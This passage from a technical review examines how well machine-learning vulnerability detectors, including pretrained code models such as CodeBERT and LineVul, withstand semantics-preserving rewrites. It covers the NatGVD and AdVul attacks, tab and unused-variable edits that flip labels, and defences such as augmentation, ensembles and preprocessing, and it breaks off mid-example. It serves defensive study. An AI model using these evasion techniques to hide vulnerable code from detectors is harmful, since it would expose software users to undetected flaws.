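ZigZag's detectors handled unfamiliar rewrites almost as well as familiar ones, but one tool produced all of those rewrites. Risse and Böhme (2024), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran a stricter test with 11 rewrites of their own and six pretrained models. Training on a rewrite restored about two thirds of the performance lost to that rewrite. It did not help against the other rewrites, and the loss from them grew on average. Detectors trained in the usual way also failed to tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. A detector can therefore give the same answer for every rewritten version of a function without detecting the flaw in it.

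### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

Earlier experiments usually tested a model on rewrites similar to those in its training data. Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, for example, trained on names chosen by gradient and tested on names chosen at random, but both edits are renamings. A model could do well on such a test because it has learned to ignore irrelevant edits in general, or only because it has got used to one kind of edit.

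The first of Risse and Böhme's two algorithms separates these possibilities. It takes a training set Tr, a test set Te and N rewrites. Tr_k and Te_k are the same sets after rewrite k has changed every function in them, and s(A, B) is the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. The algorithm computes three averages, all relative to the ordinary score s(Tr, Te):

$$o_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big[s(Tr,Te_k)-s(Tr,Te)\big]$$

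$$o_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big[s(Tr_k,Te_k)-s(Tr,Te)\big]$$

$$o_3=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_k\sum_{j\neq k}\big[s(Tr_k,Te_j)-s(Tr,Te)\big]$$

The first average, o₁, is the damage that rewriting does to an ordinary model. The second, o₂, is the damage that remains after training on the same rewrite, and the third, o₃, is the damage that remains after training on a different one. If training on one rewrite taught the model to ignore irrelevant edits in general, o₃ would be close to o₂.

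Ten of the rewrites each make one kind of change: renaming the function, renaming its parameters, reordering the parameters, inserting whitespace, inserting a comment, inserting unexecuted code, removing all comments, pasting code from the training set into a comment, moving the function's body into a new function, or adding a second function and a call to it. The eleventh picks one of these ten at random for each function. Most of the rewritten code looks ordinary, and only renaming the parameters made it less natural than the original by a standard measure of how predictable code is.

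The six models are UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. All are transformers that read code as tokens, and the first five ranked between 1st and 12th on the leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a widely used benchmark for code models. Risse and Böhme fine-tuned them on two datasets. The first is CodeXGLUE's vulnerability dataset, which comes from Devign and contains 26,400 C functions from FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU, 45.6% of them labelled vulnerable. The second is VulDeePecker's dataset, from which they removed duplicates and words that revealed the label, such as "bad" in a comment above a vulnerable function.

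### What training restored

The table gives averages over the six models. The score is accuracy (the share of functions labelled correctly) for CodeXGLUE and F1 for VulDeePecker.

| Dataset | Ordinary score | Change when the test set is rewritten | After training on the same rewrite | After training on a different rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | 0.657 | −0.025 | −0.007 | −0.032 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.872 | −0.043 | −0.008 | −0.059 |

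Detectors trained on the same rewrite they were tested on recovered 69.0% of the lost accuracy on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. When the training rewrite was different, the loss grew by 30.2% on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

The last figure is misleadingly large because it appears to be an average of six percentages, one per model, and some of the models had lost very little to begin with. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker, for example, grew from 0.6 points to 2.0, which is a small change in points but a large percentage increase. The average loss across the six models on VulDeePecker grew from 4.3 points to 5.9, or by 37%. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa even did slightly better on that dataset after training on a different rewrite, but all six models did worse on CodeXGLUE.

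Training on one rewrite gave no general protection against others and even hurt performance on them. One likely reason is that the rewritten functions replace the originals in the training set, whereas ordinary data augmentation keeps both. For example, a model trained only on functions with an inserted comment may be tested on functions that lack the comment and have reordered parameters, so the test code differs from the training code in two ways. A supplementary analysis supports this explanation. Risse and Böhme compared each retrained model's score on rewritten code with its own score on unaltered code, and the drop was very similar to that of ordinary models. Some of the extra loss therefore probably comes from training only on altered code rather than from greater sensitivity to new rewrites.

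Training on a mixture of rewrites worked better than training on a single different one. In a further experiment on CodeXGLUE, the researchers left out one of the first ten rewrites, applied a random one of the other nine to each training function, and tested on the one they had left out. This restored part of the lost accuracy for all six models, though less than training on the tested rewrite itself. As the researchers had expected, similar rewrites in the set help. For example, a model trained on functions with ordinary comments added is partly prepared for comments that contain code.

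### Which errors the rewrites caused

Accuracy losses differed widely between rewrites. On average, adding whitespace lowered each model's accuracy by less than one point, and renaming lowered it by about one point or less. Adding a second function and a call to it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model, and pasting training code into a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5. Moving the body into a new function substantially lowered only CodeBERT's accuracy, and a plain comment hurt UniXcoder far more than the others. UniXcoder's performance had changed little in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, but that experiment rewrote conditions, loops and comparisons in the code. A language model that researchers hardened and then attacked again in 2026 also resisted some attacks better than others.

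Accuracy also counts false alarms and missed vulnerabilities equally, so a loss of accuracy does not measure evasion. On CodeXGLUE, rewriting raised the average false-positive rate by 3.5 points and average recall by only 0.4. However, recall fell by 9.7 points for VulBERTa and rose by 7.9 for CodeBERT. On VulDeePecker, the false-positive rate barely changed, and the main effect was more missed vulnerabilities. VulBERTa missed 10.2% of the vulnerable code before rewriting and 19.6% after it. Training on the same rewrite eliminated this increase, but training on a different one left 7.3 points of it.

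These error rates are only a rough guide because they are inconsistent with the reported accuracy. On CodeXGLUE, UniXcoder's recall of 78.7% and false-positive rate of 14.2% imply an accuracy of about 83%, but its reported accuracy is 69.3%. Risse and Böhme took each model's highest accuracy over ten passes through the training data and probably chose the best value of every other metric separately.

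Nor do the results show how many vulnerabilities an attacker could hide by choosing the most damaging of the 11 rewrites for each function.

### Adversarial training in the preprint

All of these models trained on rewrites made in advance. In the study's 2023 preprint, *Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme also trained CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart adversarially. They used the method of Yefet, Alon and Yahav, which adds a variable declaration to the function and uses gradients to pick the wording that raises the model's loss most. They tested the models on CodeXGLUE under the 11 ordinary rewrites.

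Compared with normal training, average accuracy on the rewritten code rose by 0.2 points for VulBERTa, fell by 1.4 points for CoTexT and did not change for PLBart. Searching for the worst case during training therefore gave no protection that carried over to the new rewrites. However, the search covered only one kind of edit, whereas in the test where Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw large gains, the attacker and the trainer used the same eight kinds. The adversarial training experiment is also weaker evidence than the data augmentation results because the final version of the study leaves it out.

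### Telling a flaw from its fix

A good detector must keep its answer when an edit is irrelevant and change it when an edit removes the flaw. Robust training addresses only the first requirement. The second algorithm tests whether a detector changes its answer when the flaw is removed.

For this test, Risse and Böhme built a dataset called VulnPatchPairs. CodeXGLUE contains functions as they stood before a security fix, but not the fixed versions. It does record the commit that made each fix, so the researchers extracted the fixed functions from the FFmpeg and QEMU repositories. VulnPatchPairs contains 13,100 vulnerable functions, each with its patched counterpart. The researchers trained each model once on the ordinary CodeXGLUE data and once on the pairs, and tested both versions of each model on both test sets.

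| Average accuracy of six models | Tested on ordinary functions | Tested on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary functions | 0.657 | 0.434 |
| Trained on pairs | 0.559 | 0.598 |

Half of the functions in the pairs are vulnerable, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best of the ordinarily trained models, VulBERTa, reached 0.527, and PLBart and CoTexT were also close to 0.5. A detector that gives both functions in every pair the same label scores exactly 0.5, because it is right about only one of them.

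UniXcoder (0.414), GraphCodeBERT (0.342) and CodeBERT (0.294) pulled the average below chance. If a is the share of pairs in which a model labels both functions correctly and b is the share in which it gets both wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

For CodeBERT, b must exceed a by about 41 percentage points, so in at least 41% of the pairs it labeled the patched function vulnerable and the vulnerable one safe. This is strange, because a model that is wrong so consistently must be detecting some real difference between the two versions. Reversing its answers would give an accuracy of 0.706, yet CodeBERT reached only 0.571 when it trained on the pairs directly, where it could have learned the same difference. The study does not explain this, so the below-chance average deserves some caution. The finding that no ordinarily trained model did much better than guessing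 does not depend on that average.

Even that finding is based on labels rather than scores. If a detector gives a vulnerable function a probability of 0.9 and its patched version 0.7, it correctly ranks the patched version as safer. But with a threshold of 0.5 it flags both, so the ranking doesn't improve its accuracy. Counting how often the vulnerable version gets the higher score would reveal this partial recognition.

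Training on rewritten code did not improve the average score on the pairs. In the Risse and Böhme preprint, three models averaged 0.518 after normal training and 0.517 after training on rewritten code. The second average covers 33 trained models, one for each combination of model and rewrite.

This is a serious problem for robust training. A detector might flag `read_tag`, the function with the missing length check, because it contains a copying loop and belongs to a parser, and such functions are often vulnerable. With enough training on rewrites, the detector could learn to flag every renamed or restructured version, which would give it a complete resistance of 100%. But it would also flag the function after a developer added the missing check. Its false-positive rate on ordinary harmless functions could still be low, since most of them do not look like parsers, so only a comparison with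 the patched version would reveal the problem. An attacker would only need to find an edit that disguises the parser.

Training on the pairs helped only a little. It raised accuracy on the pairs to 59.8%, but accuracy on ordinary functions was only 55.9%. Risse and Böhme call the second result notably better than random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a detector that labelled everything harmless would be right about 54% of the time on this dataset.

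### Doubtful labels

These results depend on labels that are often wrong. Risse and Böhme examined 100 random functions labeled vulnerable in CodeXGLUE. They confirmed a vulnerability in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide about the other nine within ten minutes each. They argue that correct labels might change the absolute scores but should leave the comparisons much the same.

This is reasonable for the first algorithm, because it compares models that all learned from the same faulty labels. It is less convincing for the pairs, where the researchers compare the scores with a fixed value of 0.5. If the function labeled vulnerable is actually harmless, both functions in the pair are harmless, and a perfect detector matches only one of the two labels. With genuine vulnerabilities in 68 to 77 of every 100 pairs, a perfect detector would score between 84% and 88.5%. The models score around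 50%, far below that, so bad labels in the test set cannot alone explain the failure. Bad labels in the training set may have contributed.

A patch can be faulty too. *Vul-RAG* (2024), which introduced another collection of pairs called PairVul, checks whether the patched code is safe. It started with 4,667 pairs and kept 4,314.

### Why ZigZag's unfamiliar rewrites looked easier

ZigZag's results seem to contradict the new ones. By the measure used here, training ZigZag's slice-based detector removed about 87% of the increase in missed vulnerabilities under the rewrites it had trained on and 83% under the others. In the 2024 test on CodeXGLUE, training recovered 69% of the lost accuracy under the rewrites used in training, but it made the loss 30% larger under the others.

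Much of the gap probably comes from what counted as a new rewrite. Li and colleagues made all eight of their rewrites with Tigress, whose side effects probably made the held-out rewrites easier for the trained detectors. Risse and Böhme's ten basic rewrites have little in common, apart from a few that all insert text.

The training data also differed. ZigZag trained on three rewrites at once and kept the original programs, while the models in the 2024 test trained on a single rewrite without the originals. The experiment with the random mixture comes closest to ZigZag's conditions. Training there also gave some protection against the rewrite left out of the mixture, so the two studies agree at least in direction.

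The initial damage also differed greatly. Tigress reduced the slice-based detector's F1 from 88.1% to 35.7% over the full test set, so there was much to recover. Even after ZigZag, the held-out rewrites caused about ten more misses per 100 vulnerable functions than unaltered code did. By contrast, the entire average loss on CodeXGLUE was 2.5 points of accuracy. The data are unlikely to explain this difference, since VulDeePecker's examples come from the same two US collections as ZigZag's, and F1 there fell by only 4.3 points. Heavier rewrites and older networks without pretraining are more plausible causes.

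On CodeXGLUE, models trained on a different rewrite had 2.3 points more recall on rewritten code than ordinary models had on the original code, but the false-positive rate rose by 5.3 points, so accuracy fell. Measuring only recall would therefore make the training look successful. ZigZag, by contrast, had lowered both the false-negative and false-positive rates.

ZigZag's method may still generalise better than plain augmentation. Running it on Risse and Böhme's rewrites would settle the question, but neither study did so.

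### The same rewrites against a larger model

*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector built from two 32-billion-parameter language models on four of the rewrites. The first model writes queries that search a graph of the program for suspicious paths, and a tool then cuts the code down to the statements connected to those paths. The second model labels this slice as vulnerable or safe. The slices are 68% to 91% smaller than the original code, which should leave less irrelevant code to mislead the detector. Neither model was trained on the rewrites.

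Removing comments had no effect because the slices contain none. The table shows recall under the other three rewrites. FormAI consists of C programs written by language models, and SVEN contains real security fixes that the detector had not trained on.

| Rewrite | FormAI | PrimeVul | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 45.0% | 95.3% |
| Parameters renamed | 80.5% | 47.5% | 69.8% |
| Unexecuted code inserted | 80.0% | 32.5% | 62.8% |
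| Body moved into a new function | 80.0% | 67.5% | 86.8% |

Lekssays and colleagues conclude that the detector is robust, but their results support this only on FormAI, not on SVEN or PrimeVul. Inserting unexecuted code made the detector miss at least 34% of the vulnerabilities it had previously found on SVEN and at least 28% on PrimeVul, though the PrimeVul test set has only 40 vulnerable functions. Accuracy on SVEN still rose from 60.2% to 62.2% because the detector raised fewer false alarms, so accuracy alone would not reveal the missed vulnerabilities.

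The researchers describe rewriting the slices, not the full source code. If so, the slicing step could not discard the inserted code, and the complete system might do better. But the second model, which makes the final decision, was clearly vulnerable to edits as simple as renaming parameters.

### Pairs as a standard test

Tests with vulnerable and patched versions have become common. PrimeVul now has a subset of 5,480 pairs, which *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses to compare detectors that look up information about past vulnerabilities. *ObliVul* (2026) also uses PrimeVul's pairs and adds a second set from the Linux kernel.

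*PatchCon* (2026) also trains on the pairs, using a contrastive objective that pushes the model's internal representation of a vulnerable function away from that of its patched version. It gives these pairs more weight than pairs of unrelated functions. It scored higher on pairs than the other models in its comparison, even for vulnerabilities absent from the training data. This method complements training on rewrites, because the model learns which differences matter as well as which to ignore.

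### Whether one function is enough

A more basic objection is that a function's code is often not enough to determine whether there is a vulnerability. If every caller of `read_tag` checks the length first, the program has no vulnerability, even though the function's code is unchanged.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) investigated how common this is in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. They reviewed 81 papers on learned detectors from leading conferences and journals and found that 88% treat detection as a yes-or-no question about a single function. They took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently examined all 300 functions, which took more than 150 hours, and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

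The researchers confirmed 151 of the functions as the source of a vulnerability. In every case, establishing the vulnerability required information from outside the function, most often what another function returns or which arguments the callers pass. They also tried to invent contexts in which 90 functions labelled secure would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

For Devign, the dataset behind VulnPatchPairs, they confirmed 47 of the 100 labels, compared with 68 in the earlier check. The two checks used different samples, and the later one counted a function as vulnerable only if the flaw originated there, not if a developer had changed it to accommodate a fix elsewhere. At that rate, even a perfect detector would score about 74% on VulnPatchPairs.

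If the function alone does not show whether it is vulnerable, high benchmark scores must come from something else. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, without word order. It reached an F1 of 62% on Devign and 86% on BigVul, where the best published detectors had 68% and 96%. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, against 48% for the best detector, so word counts do not explain the scores on every dataset. Where they do, robust training may only protect a detector's ability to recognise vocabulary.

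This argument sets a strict standard, however, because a missing length check is evidence of a vulnerability even when it is not proof. A human reviewer would mention it without tracing every caller. Lack of context limits how accurate a function-level detector can be, but the detector can still do better than guessing. Nor does lack of context fully explain the poor results on VulnPatchPairs, since the patch changed the function's own text. A detector that had learned to detect the missing check should at least have given the patched version a lower score.

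Newer evaluations have begun to include the context. *SBVUL* (2026) tests its detector on 200 of PrimeVul's pairs and fetches the project's repository for each. Risse and colleagues recommend providing context but warn that it may not be enough, since detectors that ignore it can already score well on the existing benchmarks. They suggest that a detector could instead produce a test case that exploits the flaw, which anyone could check by running it.

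## Graph-based detectors and natural-looking rewrites

All six models in Risse and Böhme's test process code as a sequence of tokens. Renaming should be less likely to mislead a detector that uses a graph of the program, so Rath and colleagues changed conditions and loops in ways an ordinary developer might. Of the functions they could rewrite, they hid 33% to 53% from three graph-based detectors. An ensemble and retraining both lowered that rate, but the tests don't establish how much either really helps. In *AdVul*, Katoh, Pei and Xie tried two more defences against a different attack. Their main results seem to contradict Rath and colleagues' on which detectors are fragile, mainly because Katoh, Pei and Xie count false alarms as successful attacks.

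### How a network reads a graph

The code property graph is a popular choice. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a combination of the syntax tree, the control flow graph and the program dependence graph. The syntax tree for `read_tag`, the function with the missing length check, has a node for the loop, with the condition and the copying statement beneath it. Control-flow edges lead from the condition to the copying statement, then to the counter increment, and back to the condition. Data-flow edges lead from the parameter `len` to the condition and from `input` to the copying statement.

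One of the simplest graph networks processes such a graph in layers:

$$H^{(l)}=\sigma\big(A\,H^{(l-1)}\,W^{(l-1)}\big),\qquad H^{(0)}=X$$

X has one row of numbers for each node, describing the code at that node. A is a table showing which nodes are connected, and it treats each node as connected to itself. W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer mixes a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after three layers a node's row contains information from every node within three steps. The last part of the network combines the rows into one score.

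Renaming `len` changes a few rows of X but not A. Negating an `if` condition and swapping the two branches does change A, because the edit adds a node for the negation and attaches the branches in different places. In an example from Rath and colleagues, this edit adds two nodes to the syntax tree and lengthens the path between some of the existing nodes.

Imgrund and colleagues' results support the part about renaming. They gave every variable a random twelve-letter name, removed the comments and reformatted the code. The balanced accuracy of ReVeal, a graph-based detector, fell from 63.6% to 62.3%, while that of LineVul, a token-based detector, fell from 93.1% to 50.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable code that a detector flags and the share of harmless code that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. ReVeal started much closer to that level, so it had less room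 to fall. It also fell to about 50% when the researchers obfuscated the code by renaming functions as well as variables, disguising numbers and inserting unneeded statements.

### Edits that a developer might make

Rath and colleagues' attack, NatGVD, uses six kinds of edit. Three restructure control flow in the usual ways, by exchanging loops, negating conditions and splitting compound conditions. The other three split a long assignment into several steps, write out a compound assignment such as `+=` in full, and swap the two sides of a comparison.

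The tool searches the syntax tree for every place where one of these edits is safe and produces a separate version of the function for each. It then produces versions that combine two kinds of edit or repeat one kind in several places.

The researchers wanted every edit to look like ordinary code, so they rejected dead code, conditions that are always true, and arithmetic that adds zero.

Ten people with a background in computer science or software engineering then looked at examples of the edits, and all of them found the code natural. Four would not split conditions or turn `while` loops into `for` loops themselves but had seen others do so. However, they judged short before-and-after examples, not whole rewritten functions. The researchers found that NatGVD's rewriting doubled the number of lines on average and raised cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code)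 by 133%. Most single edits change fewer than 100 characters and could easily pass unnoticed, but people might notice that a function has doubled in length even if each line looks normal.

To check validity, the researchers successfully compiled every rewritten file from the Devign dataset. Two of them also compared 100 random files with their originals by hand and found no change in behaviour. The manual check matters more, because a compiler accepts many faulty rewrites. For example, `continue` in a `for` loop still runs the increment, but in a carelessly converted `while` loop it can skip the increment, and the loop may never end. Among its safeguards, NatGVD does not swap the sides of a comparison if one side calls a function, since that call could change the value on the other side. Finding no errors in 100 files is reassuring, but the true error rate could still be up to about 3%.

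### Which detectors missed the rewritten code

The table gives NatGVD's attack success rates, counting a function as hidden if at least one rewritten version gets past the detector.

| Detector | Input | Dataset | One edit | Negated condition only | All edits and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Graph | Devign | 17.7% | 16.6% | 33.3% |
| ReVeal | Graph | Devign | 39.3% | 49.2% | 53.0% |
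| ReGVD | Graph built from tokens | Devign | 27.7% | 29.9% | 36.0% |
| UniXcoder | Tokens | Big-Vul | 7.3% | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| LineVul | Tokens | Big-Vul | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

These rates apparently leave out functions that the tool could not rewrite. Negating a condition hid 49.2% of functions from ReVeal, but all the single edits together, including that one, hid only 39.3%. This is possible only if the first figure covers just the functions that contain a suitable condition. The edits could be applied to between 31% and 63% of the vulnerable functions that each detector had found, so NatGVD probably hid at most a third of all the vulnerabilities that ReVeal had found. Some of the other functions were excluded only because the tool could not parse them in isolation, which would not stop an attacker who has the whole program.

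The attack also needs many attempts. For UniXcoder, the tool generated 28,828 versions of 178 functions in about six minutes, roughly 160 per function. Testing them all is feasible for an attacker with a private copy of the detector, but not for one who has to open a pull request for every attempt.

The size of the change to the graph does not fully explain the results. Swapping the sides of a comparison barely alters a graph, yet it hid 46.6% of eligible functions from ReVeal but only 1.9% from Devign, a network of similar design that reads a similar graph. Every single edit hid at least 28% of eligible functions from ReVeal, possibly because many of its correct detections were close to the threshold.

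Rath and colleagues conclude that graph-based models may be less robust than models that don't use graphs. But they tested the three graph networks on one dataset and the two token models on another, which weakens the comparison. UniXcoder was easier to evade than LineVul on the same dataset, but UniXcoder uses syntax trees only in pretraining. Like LineVul, it receives tokens when it classifies a function.

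### An ensemble and retraining against NatGVD

Rath and colleagues combined Devign, ReVeal and ReGVD into an ensemble that takes the majority label, so a rewritten function has to fool at least two of the three to evade it. The researchers ran the ensemble on 13,870 rewritten versions that had fooled at least one detector. They report an evasion rate of 16.9%, compared with 33% to 53% for the individual detectors.

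The rates for single detectors are shares of functions, while 16.9% appears to be a share of rewritten versions. As with ZigZag, the share of functions that an attacker could still hide may be far higher than that. But the test left out every version that had fooled none of the detectors, which makes the ensemble look worse than it would on all versions.

The ensemble also raised 55.9% more false alarms than ReGVD alone, and its precision was 6.6% lower. Rath and colleagues warn that this could be unacceptable in practice. The extra false alarms also make the ensemble's benefit harder to judge, because it may simply be flagging more code. A fairer test would be to lower ReGVD's threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the ensemble, and then attack both. The section on ensembles discusses whether voting helps more when the members make different mistakes.

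For the second defence, the researchers took 400 vulnerable functions that ReGVD had detected and set 40 aside for testing. They rewrote the other 360 into 24,835 versions and retrained ReGVD with increasing shares of these added to the original training set. They call this adversarial training, but it is data augmentation in the sense used here. Before retraining, ReGVD missed 19 of the 40 test functions (47.5%) when NatGVD rewrote them. Adding 85% of the new versions gave the best result, reducing the number missed to three (7.5%).

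This is a large improvement, and the attack was a reasonable test of the retrained model because NatGVD tries its whole list of edits against every detector. But three failures in 40 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 20%. The researchers chose the 85% mixture because it did best on the same 40 functions, so the result probably overstates the improvement a little. Training and testing also used the same kinds of edits, the case in which Risse and Böhme found that training helps most.

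The class balance is a bigger problem, because all the added versions came from vulnerable functions. About 46% of the Devign dataset is labelled vulnerable, and if the training set had the same share, adding some 21,000 vulnerable functions raised it to about 72%. Training on such data could lead a model to flag more code in general. Rath and colleagues give only the evasion rate for the retrained detector, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from recognising rewritten flaws and how much from flagging more functions.

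The defence also required nearly doubling the training set, from 21,854 functions to 42,963, to protect one detector against six kinds of edit.

### AdVul's attack and its two directions of error

Katoh and colleagues assume the attacker sees the detector's confidence score as well as its label. Their attack first removes a few consecutive lines at a time and measures the change in score to find where the detector is most sensitive. It then tries small edits in those places, keeps the one that moves the score furthest towards the wrong label, and repeats this up to ten times. The edits add or remove tabs and blank lines, insert an unused variable, add redundant parentheses, or swap equivalent operators. Apart from the operator swaps, NatGVD does not use most of these edits, and its rules exclude inserting unused variables.

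The effect can be abrupt. In one printed example, LineVul gave a vulnerable function a score of 0.9999. Adding an unused variable and one tab lowered the score only to 0.994, but adding a second tab lowered it to 0.337, below the threshold of 0.5.

The researchers attacked 100 vulnerable and 100 harmless functions that each detector had classified correctly. Their success rate covers all 200, so making the detector flag a harmless function also counts as a success.

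| Detector | Reported success rate | Vulnerable functions hidden | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 42.0% | 8 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| VulDeePecker | 44.5% | 57 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| ReGVD | 67.5% | 41 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

An attacker who wants to hide a flaw from LineVul therefore succeeds in 8% of cases, not 42%. The other errors could still do harm, for instance by overwhelming reviewers with false alarms, but an attack of that kind has a different aim.

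ReGVD was more vulnerable to a directed search than to edits applied everywhere. When Katoh and colleagues applied every possible edit of one kind to the test set, ReGVD's accuracy changed by about one point at most. The search flipped its label for 135 of the 200 functions, using fewer than two edits on average. Part of that gap may come from label changes that cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The best result against ReGVD came from choosing where to edit at random and using the scores to choose between edits, so the attack's success did not depend on ranking the lines by sensitivity.

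### Robustness depends on the attack

The two studies agree more closely than their headline results do once the two kinds of error are separated. Both tested LineVul on Big-Vul and ReGVD on the Devign functions in CodeXGLUE, and both found LineVul much harder to evade than ReGVD. NatGVD hid 2% of functions from LineVul and 36% from ReGVD, while AdVul hid 8% and 41%. AdVul's higher rates could come from its edits, from its access to scores, or partly from the small samples.

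Other attacks on LineVul have succeeded much more often. *Shield broken* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that, like NatGVD, needs only the label. It estimates the detector's confidence indirectly and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising rewrites. Its success rate against LineVul was 49.0%. The paper reports this as an improvement of 150% and 240% over two earlier label-only attacks, which implies that they succeeded about 20% and 14% of the time. Even if these rates include false alarms, as AdVul's do, three attacks on the same detector produced very different measures of its robustness. NatGVD's 2% success rate therefore measures how well LineVul withstands NatGVD's edits, and is little guide to how it would fare against other edits or a better search.

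Formatting probably explains part of LineVul's apparent strength. When Katoh and colleagues removed all tabs from the test code, LineVul's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 8.7%. Only 5.7% of the functions in this dataset are vulnerable, so LineVul must have flagged at least nine out of ten harmless functions as vulnerable. When Imgrund and colleagues reformatted the code in four common styles, LineVul's balanced accuracy fell from 93% to 58–59%, while ReVeal's stayed within 0.2 points of its original 63.6%. These results reverse the ranking in NatGVD, where ReVeal was the easiest detector to evade and LineVul the hardest.

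*Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) traced the same weakness to training. It reproduced LineVul's high score on the original dataset, then cleaned the code step by step, retraining the model each time. Removing blank lines and comments made little difference, but trimming the spaces at the start and end of each line cut LineVul's F1 score from 0.86 to 0.40 and UniXcoder's from 0.85 to 0.26. Indentation does not affect what a C program does, so both models had apparently learned an accidental difference in layout between the vulnerable and harmless functions in the dataset. NatGVD's edits leave most of a function's indentation in place, which may be why LineVul resisted them.

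### Preprocessing and retraining against AdVul

Katoh and colleagues' first defence was to remove white space from the code before passing it to LineVul, and to retrain the model on the result. Unlike robust training, preprocessing can ensure that no change of layout alters the label, even one that nobody thought of during training, if it turns every possible layout of a function into the same input. When they repeated their attack on the retrained model, its success rate fell from 42.0% to 28.5%. The model's accuracy on unaltered code was 98.8%, almost the same as before.

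They do not divide the 28.5% into missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, so the number of missed vulnerabilities may have fallen, stayed the same or risen. False alarms must have fallen by at least 19, because successes fell from 84 to 57 out of 200 and only eight of the original 84 were missed vulnerabilities.

The small loss of accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the sharp drop in F1 that other researchers found after trimming the spaces. Accuracy is a poor measure on this dataset, because a detector that flagged nothing would score about 94%. But this does not fully explain the disagreement, because a detector with 98.8% accuracy can miss at most about a fifth of the vulnerable functions. The two studies may have removed different characters, and Katoh and colleagues do not specify which ones they removed.

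Imgrund and colleagues found that a similar defence sharply reduced accuracy on the original code. They split the code into tokens, separated these with single spaces, and trained LineVul on the result. Its balanced accuracy on the original code fell from 93.1% to 65.2%, though it was a constant 65.25% across all four formatting styles, as such preprocessing should ensure. Much of the lost accuracy probably never reflected an ability to find flaws. A second version, trained on uniformly formatted code, scored 83.6% on the original code and about 68% on the reformatted code. Both versions did better than ordinary LineVul once the layout changed.

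A team that uses such preprocessing also has to apply it the same way in training and deployment. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* reports that PDBERT, a detector whose normal preprocessing keeps line breaks, lost about 6.9% of its performance when the researchers removed them.

For their second defence, Katoh and colleagues applied their edits to 100 randomly chosen training functions and added the results to LineVul's training data. This is also data augmentation, but on a far smaller scale than Rath and colleagues' 21,000 additions. The attack's success rate fell to 24.0%, and accuracy on unaltered code was 99.05%. By the same reasoning as before, at least 28 of the 36 attack successes that this defence prevented must have been false alarms.

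So small an addition may have helped because of the mix of functions in it. If the 100 functions matched the rest of the dataset, only about six were vulnerable, and the model learned mainly that edited harmless code is still harmless. That would reduce false alarms but do little to expose hidden vulnerabilities. It could even make evasion easier, if the model came to associate the edits themselves with harmless code. Rath and colleagues had the reverse imbalance, since they added only vulnerable functions, and they measured only evasion. In both experiments, the reported improvement is the one that the added data favoured. Adding rewritten functions of both classes in their original proportions, and reporting missed vulnerabilities and false alarms separately, would show whether either kind of retraining made the detector better at distinguishing vulnerable from harmless code.

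## Training on identifier noise and on stronger attacks

The retraining experiments so far all used rewritten programs. In *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) left the programs unchanged and added noise to the numbers that represent variable and function names. Their models became much better at classifying vulnerabilities and locating the faulty lines, but the researchers never tested the models against attacks. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on examples from Strike, an attack that combines renaming with structural edits. The retrained detectors correctly labelled 65% to 72% of a set of Strike examples. But Strike had built those examples against the original detectors, so the scores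 don't show how well the retrained ones would withstand a new attack.

### How the noise works

Before a transformer processes a function, it looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Chen and colleagues add noise to the embeddings of names and leave keywords and operators unchanged. One training update has four steps:

1. The model processes the unaltered function, and the program updates the weights in the usual way.
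2. A parser finds the names in the function, and each name receives some random noise.
3. The program calculates how the loss depends on the noise and moves the noise a short step in the direction that raises the loss. It does this three times.
4. The program adds the noise to the embeddings, runs the function through the model again and updates the weights to reduce the new loss. This loss includes a penalty if the noise changes the model's predictions.

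The random noise in the second step and its adjustment in the third are:

$$\delta_i^{(0)}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2\alpha_i)$$

$$\delta_i^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_i^{(t)}+\mu\,\frac{\nabla_{\delta}L\big(M(e_i+\delta_i^{(t)}),\,y\big)}{\lVert\nabla_{\delta}L\rVert_2}\right)$$

Here e_i is the embedding of name i and δ_i is its noise. The starting noise comes from a normal distribution whose variance is larger for names with a high importance score α_i, derived from the model's attention weights. L is the loss of model M when the correct answer is y. Dividing the gradient by its length leaves only its direction, so μ alone sets the step size. Clip keeps the noise within the bound ε.

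Suppose the embedding of `len` had only two numbers, (0.30, −0.10), and the gradient was (3, 4). The gradient's length is 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). With no noise yet and a step size of 0.01, the embedding moves to (0.306, −0.092).

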